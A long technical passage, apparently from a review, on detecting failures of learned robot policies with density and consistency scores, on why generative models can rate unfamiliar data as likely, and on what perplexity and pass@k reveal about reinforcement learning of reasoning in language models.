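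To set the alarm threshold, the researchers divide further successful rollouts into two groups. They average the first group's scores at each moment of the task. For each rollout in the second group, they find the largest deviation from that average, usually measured relative to the normal spread at that moment. They then set a band around the average wide enough to cover 95% of these largest deviations. Using the largest deviation matters because a band that covered 95% of successful rollouts at each single moment could still flag most of them at some point.

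The guarantee covers false alarms on successful rollouts like those used for calibration, not how many failures the monitor catches. It also needs enough data. In simulation the second group held up to 693 rollouts, but on real robots it held between 12 and 23. With 12, even a limit set at the largest deviation observed would guarantee only a 12/13 (92%) chance that a new successful rollout raises no alarm.

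#### Results

The simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a rod, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame. The researchers made these unfamiliar by raising the camera 10 centimetres partway through. A real two-armed robot folded a red towel and cleaned up a spill. In the unfamiliar versions, the towel to be folded was crumpled and had a blue spatula beside it, and the towel for cleaning the spill was green instead of the usual white or grey.

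Xu and colleagues compared their density scores with several other signals:

- RND trains one network to copy another, random network on the demonstrations, and measures the copying error on new observations and actions.
- PCA-kmeans measures the distance from an observation to the nearest of 64 clusters of training observations.
- STAC checks whether the policy's successive predictions agree where they overlap in time.

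The table counts how often each signal had the best accuracy and how often it was among the best three. The simulation results are for policies based on flow models. The paper gives logpZO's number of wins in simulation as both nine and ten.

| Signal | Simulation, top three of 16 | Simulation, best | Real robot, top three of 12 | Real robot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 | 9 or 10 | 9 | 7 |
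| RND | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| STAC | 9 | 4 | not tested | not tested |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The density score did best overall, but another signal beat it in six or seven of the simulated comparisons and in five of the real ones. STAC was too slow for the real robot because it needs 256 predictions from the policy at each step. This took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. STAC also raised its alarms after the time an average successful run took to finish.

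Picking the best of FAIL-Detect's signals for each case gives an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A deployed monitor would probably do somewhat worse, because nobody knows beforehand which signal will be best. If 5% of successes trigger an alarm, a balanced accuracy of 76% means the monitor catches 57% of failures. The can-moving policy succeeded in 98% of 1,000 familiar test runs. At those rates, its monitor would raise about 11 genuine alarms and 49 false ones.

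Many alarms coincided with visible events, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper or both arms dropping the hammer. An observation score can detect a bad action only after the action has changed the scene, whereas an action score could in principle detect it as soon as the policy chose it. The researchers also found that their learned scores sometimes relied on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

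The results in unfamiliar settings bear most directly on whether a strange situation implies failure. With the green towel, one policy still succeeded in 76% of 50 runs. Yet when the researchers calibrated the thresholds only on familiar settings, most signals became less accurate in the real-robot tests, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been justified. They reduced the problem by recalibrating with successful rollouts from the new setting, which is possible only after the robot has succeeded there several times.

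#### Signals that include the policy's actions

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing. STAC can detect a policy whose successive predictions disagree, even when the scene looks ordinary. But it would probably miss a policy like the cup-grasping one, which can respond to a strange image by repeating a recorded movement, because successive predictions from the same recording agree.

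*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) proposes scoring a window of recent observations and actions together, with a threshold set from successful rollouts. Such a joint score can respond to both the flooded road and the car that runs a red light. The score alone would not show which had happened, so it would help to report the observation and action parts separately.

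### Harmless anomalies

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) argue in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* that a monitor has to separate harmless anomalies, such as a fly landing on the table, from failures. Their system, FIDeL, first compares features of the current image with those stored from demonstrations, and sets thresholds for different parts of the image. If enough of the image is unusual, FIDeL gives a vision-language model a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a demonstration and a map of the suspicious areas. The model then classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a threat to the task.

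Before adding this filter, the researchers compared statistical signals on two sets of data. One contains ten tasks that people performed by steering a robot, with anomalies such as someone walking past or a spilled cup. The other contains soldering done by a learned policy. The figures show how often an anomalous image scores as stranger than a normal one, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Signal | Ten tasks | Soldering |
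|---|---|---|
| Distance between image features | 70.5% | 86.7% |
| logpZO | 65.2% | 82.6% |
| lopO (log-likelihood) | 58.3% | 76.2% |
| Reconstruction error | 49.9% | 81.1% |
| STAC | not tested | 53.6% |

The log-likelihood did worse than both logpZO and the feature distance on each set. This may be partly because it is hard to compute for high-dimensional observations. Density models can also give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones, a problem discussed in the next section.

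Even the best signal was much worse at detecting failures than anomalies. When Rolland and colleagues stopped counting harmless anomalies as correct detections, the share of harmless soldering images that their unfiltered system passed fell by 23%. The filter recovered much of this loss, and with it the system detected 85.8% of failures and passed 74.8% of everything else. However, the filter also discarded a few failures, and running a vision-language model at every alarm takes a lot of computation.

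The filter works because it uses information that the demonstrations do not contain. A few dozen recordings of soldering can show that loose screws on the table are unusual, but not that they are harmless. To judge whether they are harmless, the vision-language model relies on the written task description and its much broader training.

FIDeL still has trouble with actions whose correctness depends on earlier ones. It matches each image to the most similar moment in the demonstrations, regardless of when that moment occurred, so it may not detect when a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, since each image on its own looks familiar. A model of the demonstrators' actions that received the full history could detect this mistake because it would give a button pressed out of order a low probability.

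## Why density models can rate unfamiliar data as likely

A model trained on photographs can give a higher likelihood to unfamiliar kinds of pictures than to the kinds it was trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, and Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found this independently. Both groups trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Many researchers had expected a good density model to give unfamiliar inputs a low likelihood. People who read a low rollout score as a sign of unfamiliar behaviour rely on the same expectation.

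Nalisnick and colleagues report likelihoods in bits per dimension, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each of an image's 3,072 values. New CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.464 bits and images of house numbers took 2.389, so the average house number was about 2,290 nats more likely than the average photograph. Two other kinds of model showed the same effect, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts text. The effect occurs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

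Newer models behave the same way. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, trained diffusion models on each of four image sets and scored all four sets with each model. The ranking of the sets depended surprisingly little on which set the model was trained on.

### Explanations for the result

One explanation is that some data are easier to predict than others. A policy's score combines its entropy with its divergence from the reference model, and the same identity holds for images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that unfamiliar data can therefore score higher on average than the training data, even under a perfect model. This happens whenever the entropy of the unfamiliar data is lower than that of the training data by more than the unfamiliar data's divergence from the model. The effect can also hold for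 nearly every pair of items. If the gap between the averages is ten times the standard deviation of the difference in score between a random unfamiliar item and a random training item, the unfamiliar item scores higher in at least 99% of pairs.

The figures of Nalisnick and colleagues support this explanation. Their Glow model trained on house numbers encoded new house numbers in 2.057 bits per dimension. No code can be shorter on average than the entropy, so the entropy of house numbers is at most 2.057 bits per dimension. The model trained on CIFAR-10 encoded them in 2.389 bits, of which at least 0.332 must be divergence, or about 700 nats per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fit house numbers badly, but still gave them high likelihood because they are so predictable.

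Entropy can't be the whole explanation. House numbers practically never occur among CIFAR-10 photographs, so a perfect model would give them almost no probability and their divergence would be enormous. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that the observed likelihoods therefore also suggest some error in the model.

A closely related explanation is that simple images take few bits to encode. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks. The likelihood rose steadily and was highest when the whole image was one colour. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed file size was below −0.9, so ranking images from smallest to largest file would have given almost the same order as ranking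 them from most to least likely. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that making images greyer raised their likelihood.

Simple images also take up very little volume, which raises their density. Dauncey and colleagues calculate that all the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection fit within a set of simple images that occupies only 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the space of possible images. If a model gave this set a total probability of just 10⁻⁵⁰, it would almost never generate a digit, but its average density over the set would still be 10⁶⁶ times that of a uniform distribution.

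Models may also learn local regularities better than meaning. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a PixelCNN on pictures of clothing against a black background. An image's likelihood correlated at 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and handwritten digits, which have large black backgrounds, scored higher than clothes. The likelihood of a language-model agent's commands might have a similar problem, because much of a command is routine syntax that reveals little about what the agent is trying to do.

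Finally, the model may be wrong in places where it had no data. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trained flow models on points in two separate clusters. A flow that starts from a single bell curve can't split it into two separate parts, so it leaves a region of fairly high density between the clusters. Points in this empty middle had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of the real data. When the flow started from a distribution with two peaks, the average for the middle points fell to −40.11. But a model with one peak still gave digits a relatively high likelihood after training on a single category of clothing, so separate clusters can't be the only cause.

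*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models usually detect unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. The reference model with the lowest validation loss may therefore not be the best at detecting unfamiliar behaviour.

### Typical sets

Even a perfect model may almost never produce its most probable outcome. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, with a log-probability of 100 × log 0.8, or −22.3 nats. It would occur about once in five billion sets of 100 tosses.

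Each sequence of 80 heads and 20 tails has a log-probability of −50.0 nats and is about a trillion times less likely than 100 heads. But there are 5.4 × 10²⁰ such sequences, and their combined probability is about 10%. Most other sequences the coin produces also have about 80 heads. Across all the sequences it produces, the log-probability averages −50.0 nats, with a standard deviation of 5.5.

The *typical set* consists of the sequences whose log-probability per toss is within a chosen margin of the average. Here the average is −0.50 nats per toss, the negative of the entropy. As sequences get longer, their log-probability per toss varies less around this value, so the typical set comes to hold almost all of the probability. If the margin is reasonably small, the most likely sequence is not in the typical set.

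The same thing happens with continuous actions. Suppose a robot's demonstrators vary each of the 48 numbers in a chunk of commands independently, following a bell curve. The density is highest when every number is average, but in a real chunk most of them differ a little from the average. A policy that always outputs the average movement, which no demonstrator ever makes, would score about 24 nats per chunk higher than the demonstrators.

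### A two-sided test

If both very low and very high likelihoods are unusual, a test should look for both. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose such a test for a batch of M items. It raises an alarm if:

| average of −log p(x) over the batch − H | > ε

H is the model's entropy, estimated by averaging −log p over the training data. The threshold ε is the 99th percentile of the left-hand side over many batches of M items drawn from held-out data.

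For the coin, about 97% of sequences have between 72 and 88 heads, so their log-probabilities are between −61.1 and −38.9 nats. A test with these limits would reject 100 heads, whose log-probability is five standard deviations above the average, but a test with only the lower limit would accept it.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the two-sided test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and 100% of batches of ten. It flagged 1% of batches of new CIFAR-10 photographs. Small batches are difficult to tell apart because the likelihoods of single images from the two datasets overlap.

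One long rollout can replace a batch because it contains many decisions. The limits should come from whole rollouts by people who are not in the training data. If some demonstrators are consistently more predictable than others, those differences don't average out over a longer rollout, and limits calculated from separate decisions would be too narrow.

When actions come from a list, the test can also allow for some situations being harder to predict than others. At each decision, the researcher adds the entropy of the reference model's distribution to the log-probability of the chosen action. If the actions really come from the reference model, this sum averages zero in every situation. For the coin, it is +0.28 for each head and −1.11 for each tail, so 100 heads would total +27.7. The total would also drift upwards for a policy that always takes the most probable action.

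#### When the test fails

The test detects only differences that change the average log-likelihood. A sequence of 80 heads followed by 20 tails has a log-probability of exactly −50.0 nats, so it passes. A policy that produced this sequence every time would have zero entropy and a divergence of 50 nats from the coin. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using BiGAN and MDL* (Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which data have the same frequencies as the model but a different pattern of dependence, and so appear to fit it perfectly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem say the test has this weakness because it uses only the training data's entropy. If new data have lower entropy and higher divergence, the two differences can cancel.

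This also happened with real images. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on photographs of faces, it gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same spread of likelihoods as new photographs of faces. With a PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letter pictures as unfamiliar, fewer than the 5% of clothing batches it flagged by mistake.

### Dependence on coordinates

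Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a model could rate unfamiliar data as likely even if it matched the true data distribution exactly. The density of a data point depends on how the data are represented, but whether the point is an anomaly should not.

Suppose a robot moves its arm one metre, and the probability density of the movement's duration is 0.5 per second at one second and 0.1 per second at four seconds. If the recordings contain average speed instead of duration, the density is multiplied by the square of the duration. It stays at 0.5 for the fast movement but rises to 1.6 for the slow one, which now appears more normal.

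Le Lan and Dinh prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates can make the density the same everywhere, so neither a lower limit nor the two-sided test can detect anything. They also prove that other changes can make the densities follow almost any ranking a person chooses, or swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution as it was.

Ordinary changes of format can also affect scores. Dauncey and colleagues recoded 20 CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. This shifted each photograph's score by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. The average gap in scores between CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers was 1.08.

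Some density scores can still be useful despite the proof. Le Lan and Dinh note that ranking by density amounts to comparing the model with a uniform distribution in the chosen coordinates. A uniform distribution may be a reasonable reference for a gripper's position, if a centimetre matters equally everywhere in the workspace. But the researcher has to justify this choice from knowledge of the task, because the demonstrations can't justify it.

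Discrete actions avoid part of the problem. Renaming the options or writing them in another reversible code doesn't change their probabilities, so the construction with smooth coordinates has no direct counterpart. The choice of what counts as one option still matters, as it did for the 21 levels in MindGym, and it can reverse a ranking. For example, people might turn right 60% of the time and left 40%. If the recordings divide right turns equally into slow, medium and fast ones, each kind has a probability of 20%, and every right turn appears less likely than a left turn. Le Lan and Dinh give tokenisation as an example of such a choice in language models.

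### Evidence beyond images

The entropy effect clearly occurs in behaviour as well as in images, since MindGym's policy of always taking the most probable action outscored people. The coordinate problem follows from the definition of density, so it also applies to robots with continuous actions. The evidence about policies is much more indirect for the other explanations.

The DNA experiment by Ren and colleagues is one of the closer comparisons, because DNA is a sequence of discrete symbols. They trained a recurrent network on fragments of 250 letters from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on classes that biologists had discovered later. The network's likelihood had a *ranking accuracy* of 62.6%. As in the soldering comparison, this is the share of pairs in which the unfamiliar item scores as stranger, so guessing gives 50%. The DNA likelihoods were therefore a weak signal but better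 than guessing, whereas a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 scored 9.5% on house numbers. The DNA likelihoods depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria and can be similar in unrelated ones.

More recently, in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) found few reversals in tabular data. They scored 47 tables with a flow model, whose average ranking accuracy of 85.8% was the highest of the 14 methods tested. They attribute the scarcity of reversals to the small number of columns, usually under 100, and to weaker correlations between columns than between neighbouring pixels.

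Their definition of a reversal is strict, however. Most of the other methods must do better, and each of those must lead by more than a set margin, so a single near-tie rules out a reversal. One table, on yeast, had a ranking accuracy below 50% but did not count as a reversal.

Kim and colleagues also tested several collections of text, using a pretrained model to convert each document into a list of numbers. Ranking accuracies included 75.9% and 65.5% on two news collections, 61.9% on Amazon reviews and 50.1% on film reviews. The flow did better than six other neural methods on the news and Amazon reviews, but not on the film reviews. These results are based on the density of the converted documents rather than the probability a language model gives to their words, so they are weak evidence about scoring an agent's text token by token.

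It is hard to say whether a rollout is more like a table or an image. Each decision may have only a few options, as in a simple table, but a long rollout can contain hundreds of strongly related decisions, like the pixels in an image. The safest check is to score behaviour known to be unfamiliar, including very repetitive behaviour, before relying on a low score as a warning.

### Ratios against a background model

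Ren and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the log-likelihood under a second, more general model. For a sequence, the result is:

background ratio = sum of log [p(x_t | earlier items) / p₀(x_t | earlier items)]

The model of the familiar data is p, and the background model is p₀. The background model is trained on the same data after a random share of the items, often 10% to 20%, has been replaced. This destroys specific patterns but keeps general features such as a black background. If both models predict those features equally well, the features' contributions cancel, and a low ratio indicates unfamiliar data. The subtraction also cancels the entropy of the incoming data, as it did with the models of experts and novices.

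The ratio raised ranking accuracy from 9.5% to about 93% on house numbers and from 62.6% to 75.5% on DNA. The researchers chose the amount of noise using other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered in an earlier period. A team monitoring a policy would need to find or invent comparable examples.

For a driving policy, p could be a model of careful commuters and p₀ a model of drivers in general. Staying in lane might have a probability of 0.95 under both, which adds nothing to the log ratio. Signalling before a turn might have a probability of 0.9 under p and 0.3 under p₀, which adds 1.1 nats. A low ratio would mean the careful commuters' habits explain the driving no better than general habits do.

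The ratio is much less informative about behaviour that neither model has learned. If reversing away from a flood has a probability of 0.001 under both models, it adds zero to the log ratio, just as staying in lane does. Le Lan and Dinh point out that choosing a background model amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. They also show that the ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates, but Dauncey and colleagues note that the way the background model is made can reintroduce that dependence. For example, replacing pixels with uniformly random values assumes a particular scale for the pixels.

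### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary file compressor as the background model. They subtract the number of bits the compressor needs for an image from the number the trained model needs. A high result suggests that the image is unfamiliar, because the compressor needs fewer bits for it than a model trained on the familiar data does.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised ranking accuracy for house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0%. It worked less well on images that resemble the training data. PixelCNN++'s accuracy rose only from 52.6% to 53.5% for CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs, and fell from 64.2% to 58.9% for another set of natural images. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that a complexity correction also works for diffusion models.

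In the coin example, the correction could detect 80 heads followed by 20 tails, which the two-sided test misses. Under the coin's own model, that sequence takes 72 bits and 100 heads takes 32. A compressor that exploits repetition could describe either much more briefly, so the correction would flag both. False alarms are easy to limit in theory. If a sequence comes from the model, the chance that a compressor chosen in advance describes it in at least k fewer bits than the model is at most 2⁻ᵏ. For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million.

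For a policy, the researcher could compress the rollout's list of actions. General-purpose compressors need some length before they save anything, so the method suits rollouts of thousands of actions better than a 20-action game. It could also miss repetitive agents like those in MindGym, because the reference network begins to predict the repetition, which leaves the compressor little to save.

Abolfazli and colleagues replace the fixed compressor with a model fitted to the new data. They flag the new data as anomalous if encoding it takes fewer bits with its own model than with the model of normal data, even after adding the bits needed to describe the new model. Counting these bits matters because a sufficiently complicated model could fit any small sample. They tested the method on slightly altered handwritten digits and on heart recordings from patients with Kawasaki disease, and report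 better detection than similar methods. Applying the method to behaviour would mean fitting a second model to a batch of the policy's rollouts.

### Ensembles and gradients

Choi and colleagues build the disagreement between separately trained models into the score. They train five models and calculate:

ensemble score = average of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

The score's variance term penalises items on which the models in the ensemble disagree. In experiments, the score detected images of house numbers even though each model gave them a high likelihood. This was surprising because, in theory, the score should not detect data that are merely too likely. For an ensemble fitted to a bell curve in many dimensions, the score was still highest at the centre, where real samples almost never lie.

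Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result. On digits and clothing, Ren and colleagues obtained a ranking accuracy of 22.1% with the ensemble score and 8.9% with plain likelihood, both worse than guessing. On DNA, the ensemble score reached 62.8%, almost the same as plain likelihood.

Applied to a policy, the ensemble score would probably miss behaviour that is too predictable. Models that have all learned the coin's probabilities would give 100 heads similar likelihoods. The score is also hard to compare across rollouts of different lengths. If two models' log-likelihoods differ by a steady amount at every decision, the variance grows with the square of the number of decisions, while the average log-likelihood grows only in proportion to it, so the variance would dominate the score in long rollouts.

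Dauncey and colleagues instead measure how strongly training on an item would change the model's parameters. They calculate this separately for each layer and compare it with the values for familiar data. Changing the coordinates of the data doesn't affect the result. The method did better than the two-sided test for most combinations of model and image set. It needs access to the reference model's parameters, so it can't be used on models that are available only through a commercial interface.

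### Densities on learned features

Another approach keeps the likelihood but changes what the model scores. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of features, then fit a diffusion model to those lists. They find that likelihood then performs about as well as the best other methods, and conclude that the problem comes from the properties of raw images, not from likelihood itself. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) also uses a pretrained network, but to adjust the entropy of the inputs according to how similar they are in meaning.

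Like FIDeL's vision-language model, the pretrained network supplies outside knowledge, but it also introduces new coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh show that even when features capture only relevant, meaningful properties, stretching them can change which inputs have higher density. Good results with one pretrained network therefore don't guarantee good results with another.

For rollouts, the features could be simple counts, like those in MindGym's simulated experiments, or the output of a network trained on many kinds of behaviour. But a density model fitted to features can detect only the differences that the features preserve. If a network learned to recognise which task a robot is doing, it might discard how hard the robot grips, and the density model could then assign a high likelihood to rollouts in which the robot crushes every cup.

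## What the score says about reinforcement learning of reasoning in language models

Language models solve far more mathematics and programming problems after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training raises the probability of the ones marked right. Researchers disagree about whether the model discovers reasoning that its base model lacked, or learns to give on the first attempt solutions that the base model would have found once in ten or a hundred attempts. Both sides have cited perplexity under the base model as evidence.

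### The perplexity test

Yue and colleagues take the second view. They picked two problems at random from the 30 in the 2024 AIME competition. The base model Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained with the SimpleRL recipe each wrote 16 responses to each problem, and OpenAI's o1 supplied eight more. The researchers calculated the perplexity of the responses under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the base model's range, so their tokens were at least as predictable as those in most of the base model's own responses. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model would be very likely to generate such responses, and that its output already contained the trained model's reasoning paths.

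Two problems are a small sample. If training had created new reasoning on three of the 30 problems, a random pair would include none of those three 81% of the time. But larger comparisons have found the same pattern. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, scored responses to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, under the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Responses from a model trained with GRPO clustered tightly where the base model's likelihood was highest. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found that responses sampled at successive points in training became steadily more likely under the base model. The pattern is probably real, at least for models of this kind, but it is weak evidence that training added no new reasoning.

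A low perplexity shows that the base model gives the response's tokens a high probability on average, but the response as a whole can still be very unlikely. A 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹, so the base model would never produce that exact text in practice. The base model's own long responses are also so improbable individually that it would not, in practice, produce the same one again.

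The average also dilutes rare events, as it does in any long rollout. If 1,000 tokens of routine algebra have a perplexity of 1.16, one clever substitution that the base model would make once in a million attempts raises it only to 1.18. The solution would look ordinary in this test, although the base model would almost never find it by that route.

Training also makes models more predictable, which lowers perplexity by itself. On problems from AMC 2023, an easier competition, the trained model's entropy was 0.22 per token at the usual sampling temperature, compared with about 0.47 for the base model. By the identity described earlier, the trained model could diverge from the base model by 0.25 nats per token, and its responses could still score as well as the base model's own. Over 1,000 tokens, that divergence would add up to 250 nats. Comparing the two models' perplexities at the same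 entropy would have been more informative.

### Counting solved problems

Yue and colleagues' better evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. If a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. To estimate it, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k attempts would include a correct one:

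pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

One model can have a better pass@1 than another but a worse pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. The trained model's average pass@1 is 45%, against 2% for the base model, but its average pass@256 is 50%, against 99% for the base model.

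Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in mathematics, code and problems that include images. They also followed one GRPO run over 450 training steps on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 as percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, test problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
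| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@256 ended below the base model's on all three sets. Pass@256 fell by 5.2 points on the test problems, or about 43 of the 821. It fell even on the problems used for training.

However, Yue and colleagues overstate how regular the pattern is. They say that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark as k grows, but when they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models finished slightly above the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three did so on the Omni-MATH test problems. These differences are small, and the safer conclusion is that training hardly changed coverage at first and reduced it later.

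On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed. Luck affects these results, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all of 1,024 attempts.

Guessing is another concern, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who made 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right without any reasoning, and the curves for the other 18 looked much the same. They also read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest remaining problems. Leaving out one unclear case, they judged that the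 base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six.

Their reading may have been lenient. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct examples reaches the right answer, 73, through two errors that cancel out. It gives the sum of four numbers as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The coding results are less prone to this problem, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

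Pass@k can also rise above the base model's, so the method doesn't always produce a negative result. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and it did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

They also checked whether the trained model fell behind only because its answers had become less varied. They raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its coverage improved a little but was still lower than the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the loss.

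Pass@k counts solved problems, so it would miss a new method for a problem that the base model could already solve. It also depends on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so saying that a base model can solve a problem means only that it can do so within some practical number of attempts.

### Why coverage can shrink

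Nguyen and colleagues looked for the cause by scoring each model's responses by their likelihood under the other. As training went on, the trained model's responses became more likely under the base model, while the base model's original responses, correct or not, became less likely under the trained model.

Both changes follow if the model drops its less common approaches. As in the earlier three-option example, a policy that concentrates on the reference model's favourite option scores higher than an exact copy of that model. Scoring the base model's attempts under the trained model reveals the loss. Suppose the base model uses algebra on 70% of attempts at a problem, geometry on 20% and code on 10%, and training changes the shares to 98%, 1% and 1%. Considering only the choice of approach, the base model's attempts score −1.40 nats under the trained model and −0.80 under the base model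 itself.

These measurements are easy to confuse because the two papers use the same notation in opposite ways. In Yue and colleagues' paper, the subscript "Base" on perplexity means that the base model scored the responses, while in Nguyen and colleagues' paper it means that the base model wrote them. A model can also score its own responses, but that estimates its entropy and doesn't measure its distance from any other model.

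Nguyen and colleagues attribute the narrowing partly to how the model gathers its training data. It learns from a correct solution only if it writes one. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and gets eight attempts during training, it has a 99.2% chance of writing no correct solution and learning nothing from the problem. Most of its learning therefore comes from easier problems. Nguyen and colleagues found that updates on those problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to other problems. Across pairs of checkpoints, this interference correlated strongly with the fall in pass@128.

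Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve a problem by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate at first on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva, a separate test of quantitative problems. Training gradually led the models to stop writing code, even on Minerva. A score from the base model might not detect this shift, because the base model writes ordinary language fluently too.

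The narrowing depends on how the model is trained. With GRPO, the trained model had lower coverage than the base model at the largest number of attempts in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues then trained only on problems that the model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, and added a penalty for forgetting the base model's responses. The resulting models had higher coverage than the base model in 9 of the 12 combinations, and their first-attempt accuracy was close to that of the models trained with GRPO.

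### Sampling likely responses without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's likely responses more frequent, a similar improvement should be possible without training. Karan and Du tested this by raising the base model's probability for each complete response to the fourth power and rescaling, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

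This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose one opening word leads to a single continuation with an overall probability of 0.4, and another leads to three continuations with an overall probability of 0.2 each. With an exponent of 2, sharpening token by token gives the second opening a probability of 69%, because its total probability of 0.6 is higher. Sharpening complete responses instead gives the first opening a probability of 57%, because it leads to the most likely response.

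Nobody can list every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution by repeated revision. Their program picks a random point in a draft, has the base model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version using a rule based on both versions' likelihoods. The program never checks whether an answer is correct. With their settings, it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

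The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B got right with a single final answer. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, sharpened complete responses | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

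On MATH500, lowering the temperature recovered 67% of GRPO's gain, and sharpening complete responses recovered 87%. These results suggest that most of this improvement could have come from solutions the base model already tended to write. They also show how much the size of a training gain depends on the base model's sampling settings.

These results don't show that GRPO works by sharpening, because two methods can reach similar accuracy in different ways. MATH500 is also a poor test for new abilities. Nguyen and colleagues report that this base model solves 96% of the benchmark's problems within 256 attempts, which leaves few that it could learn to solve through training. On another model, Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO barely improved mathematics and made programming worse, so the sampling method's large lead on that model may be due to unsuccessful training.

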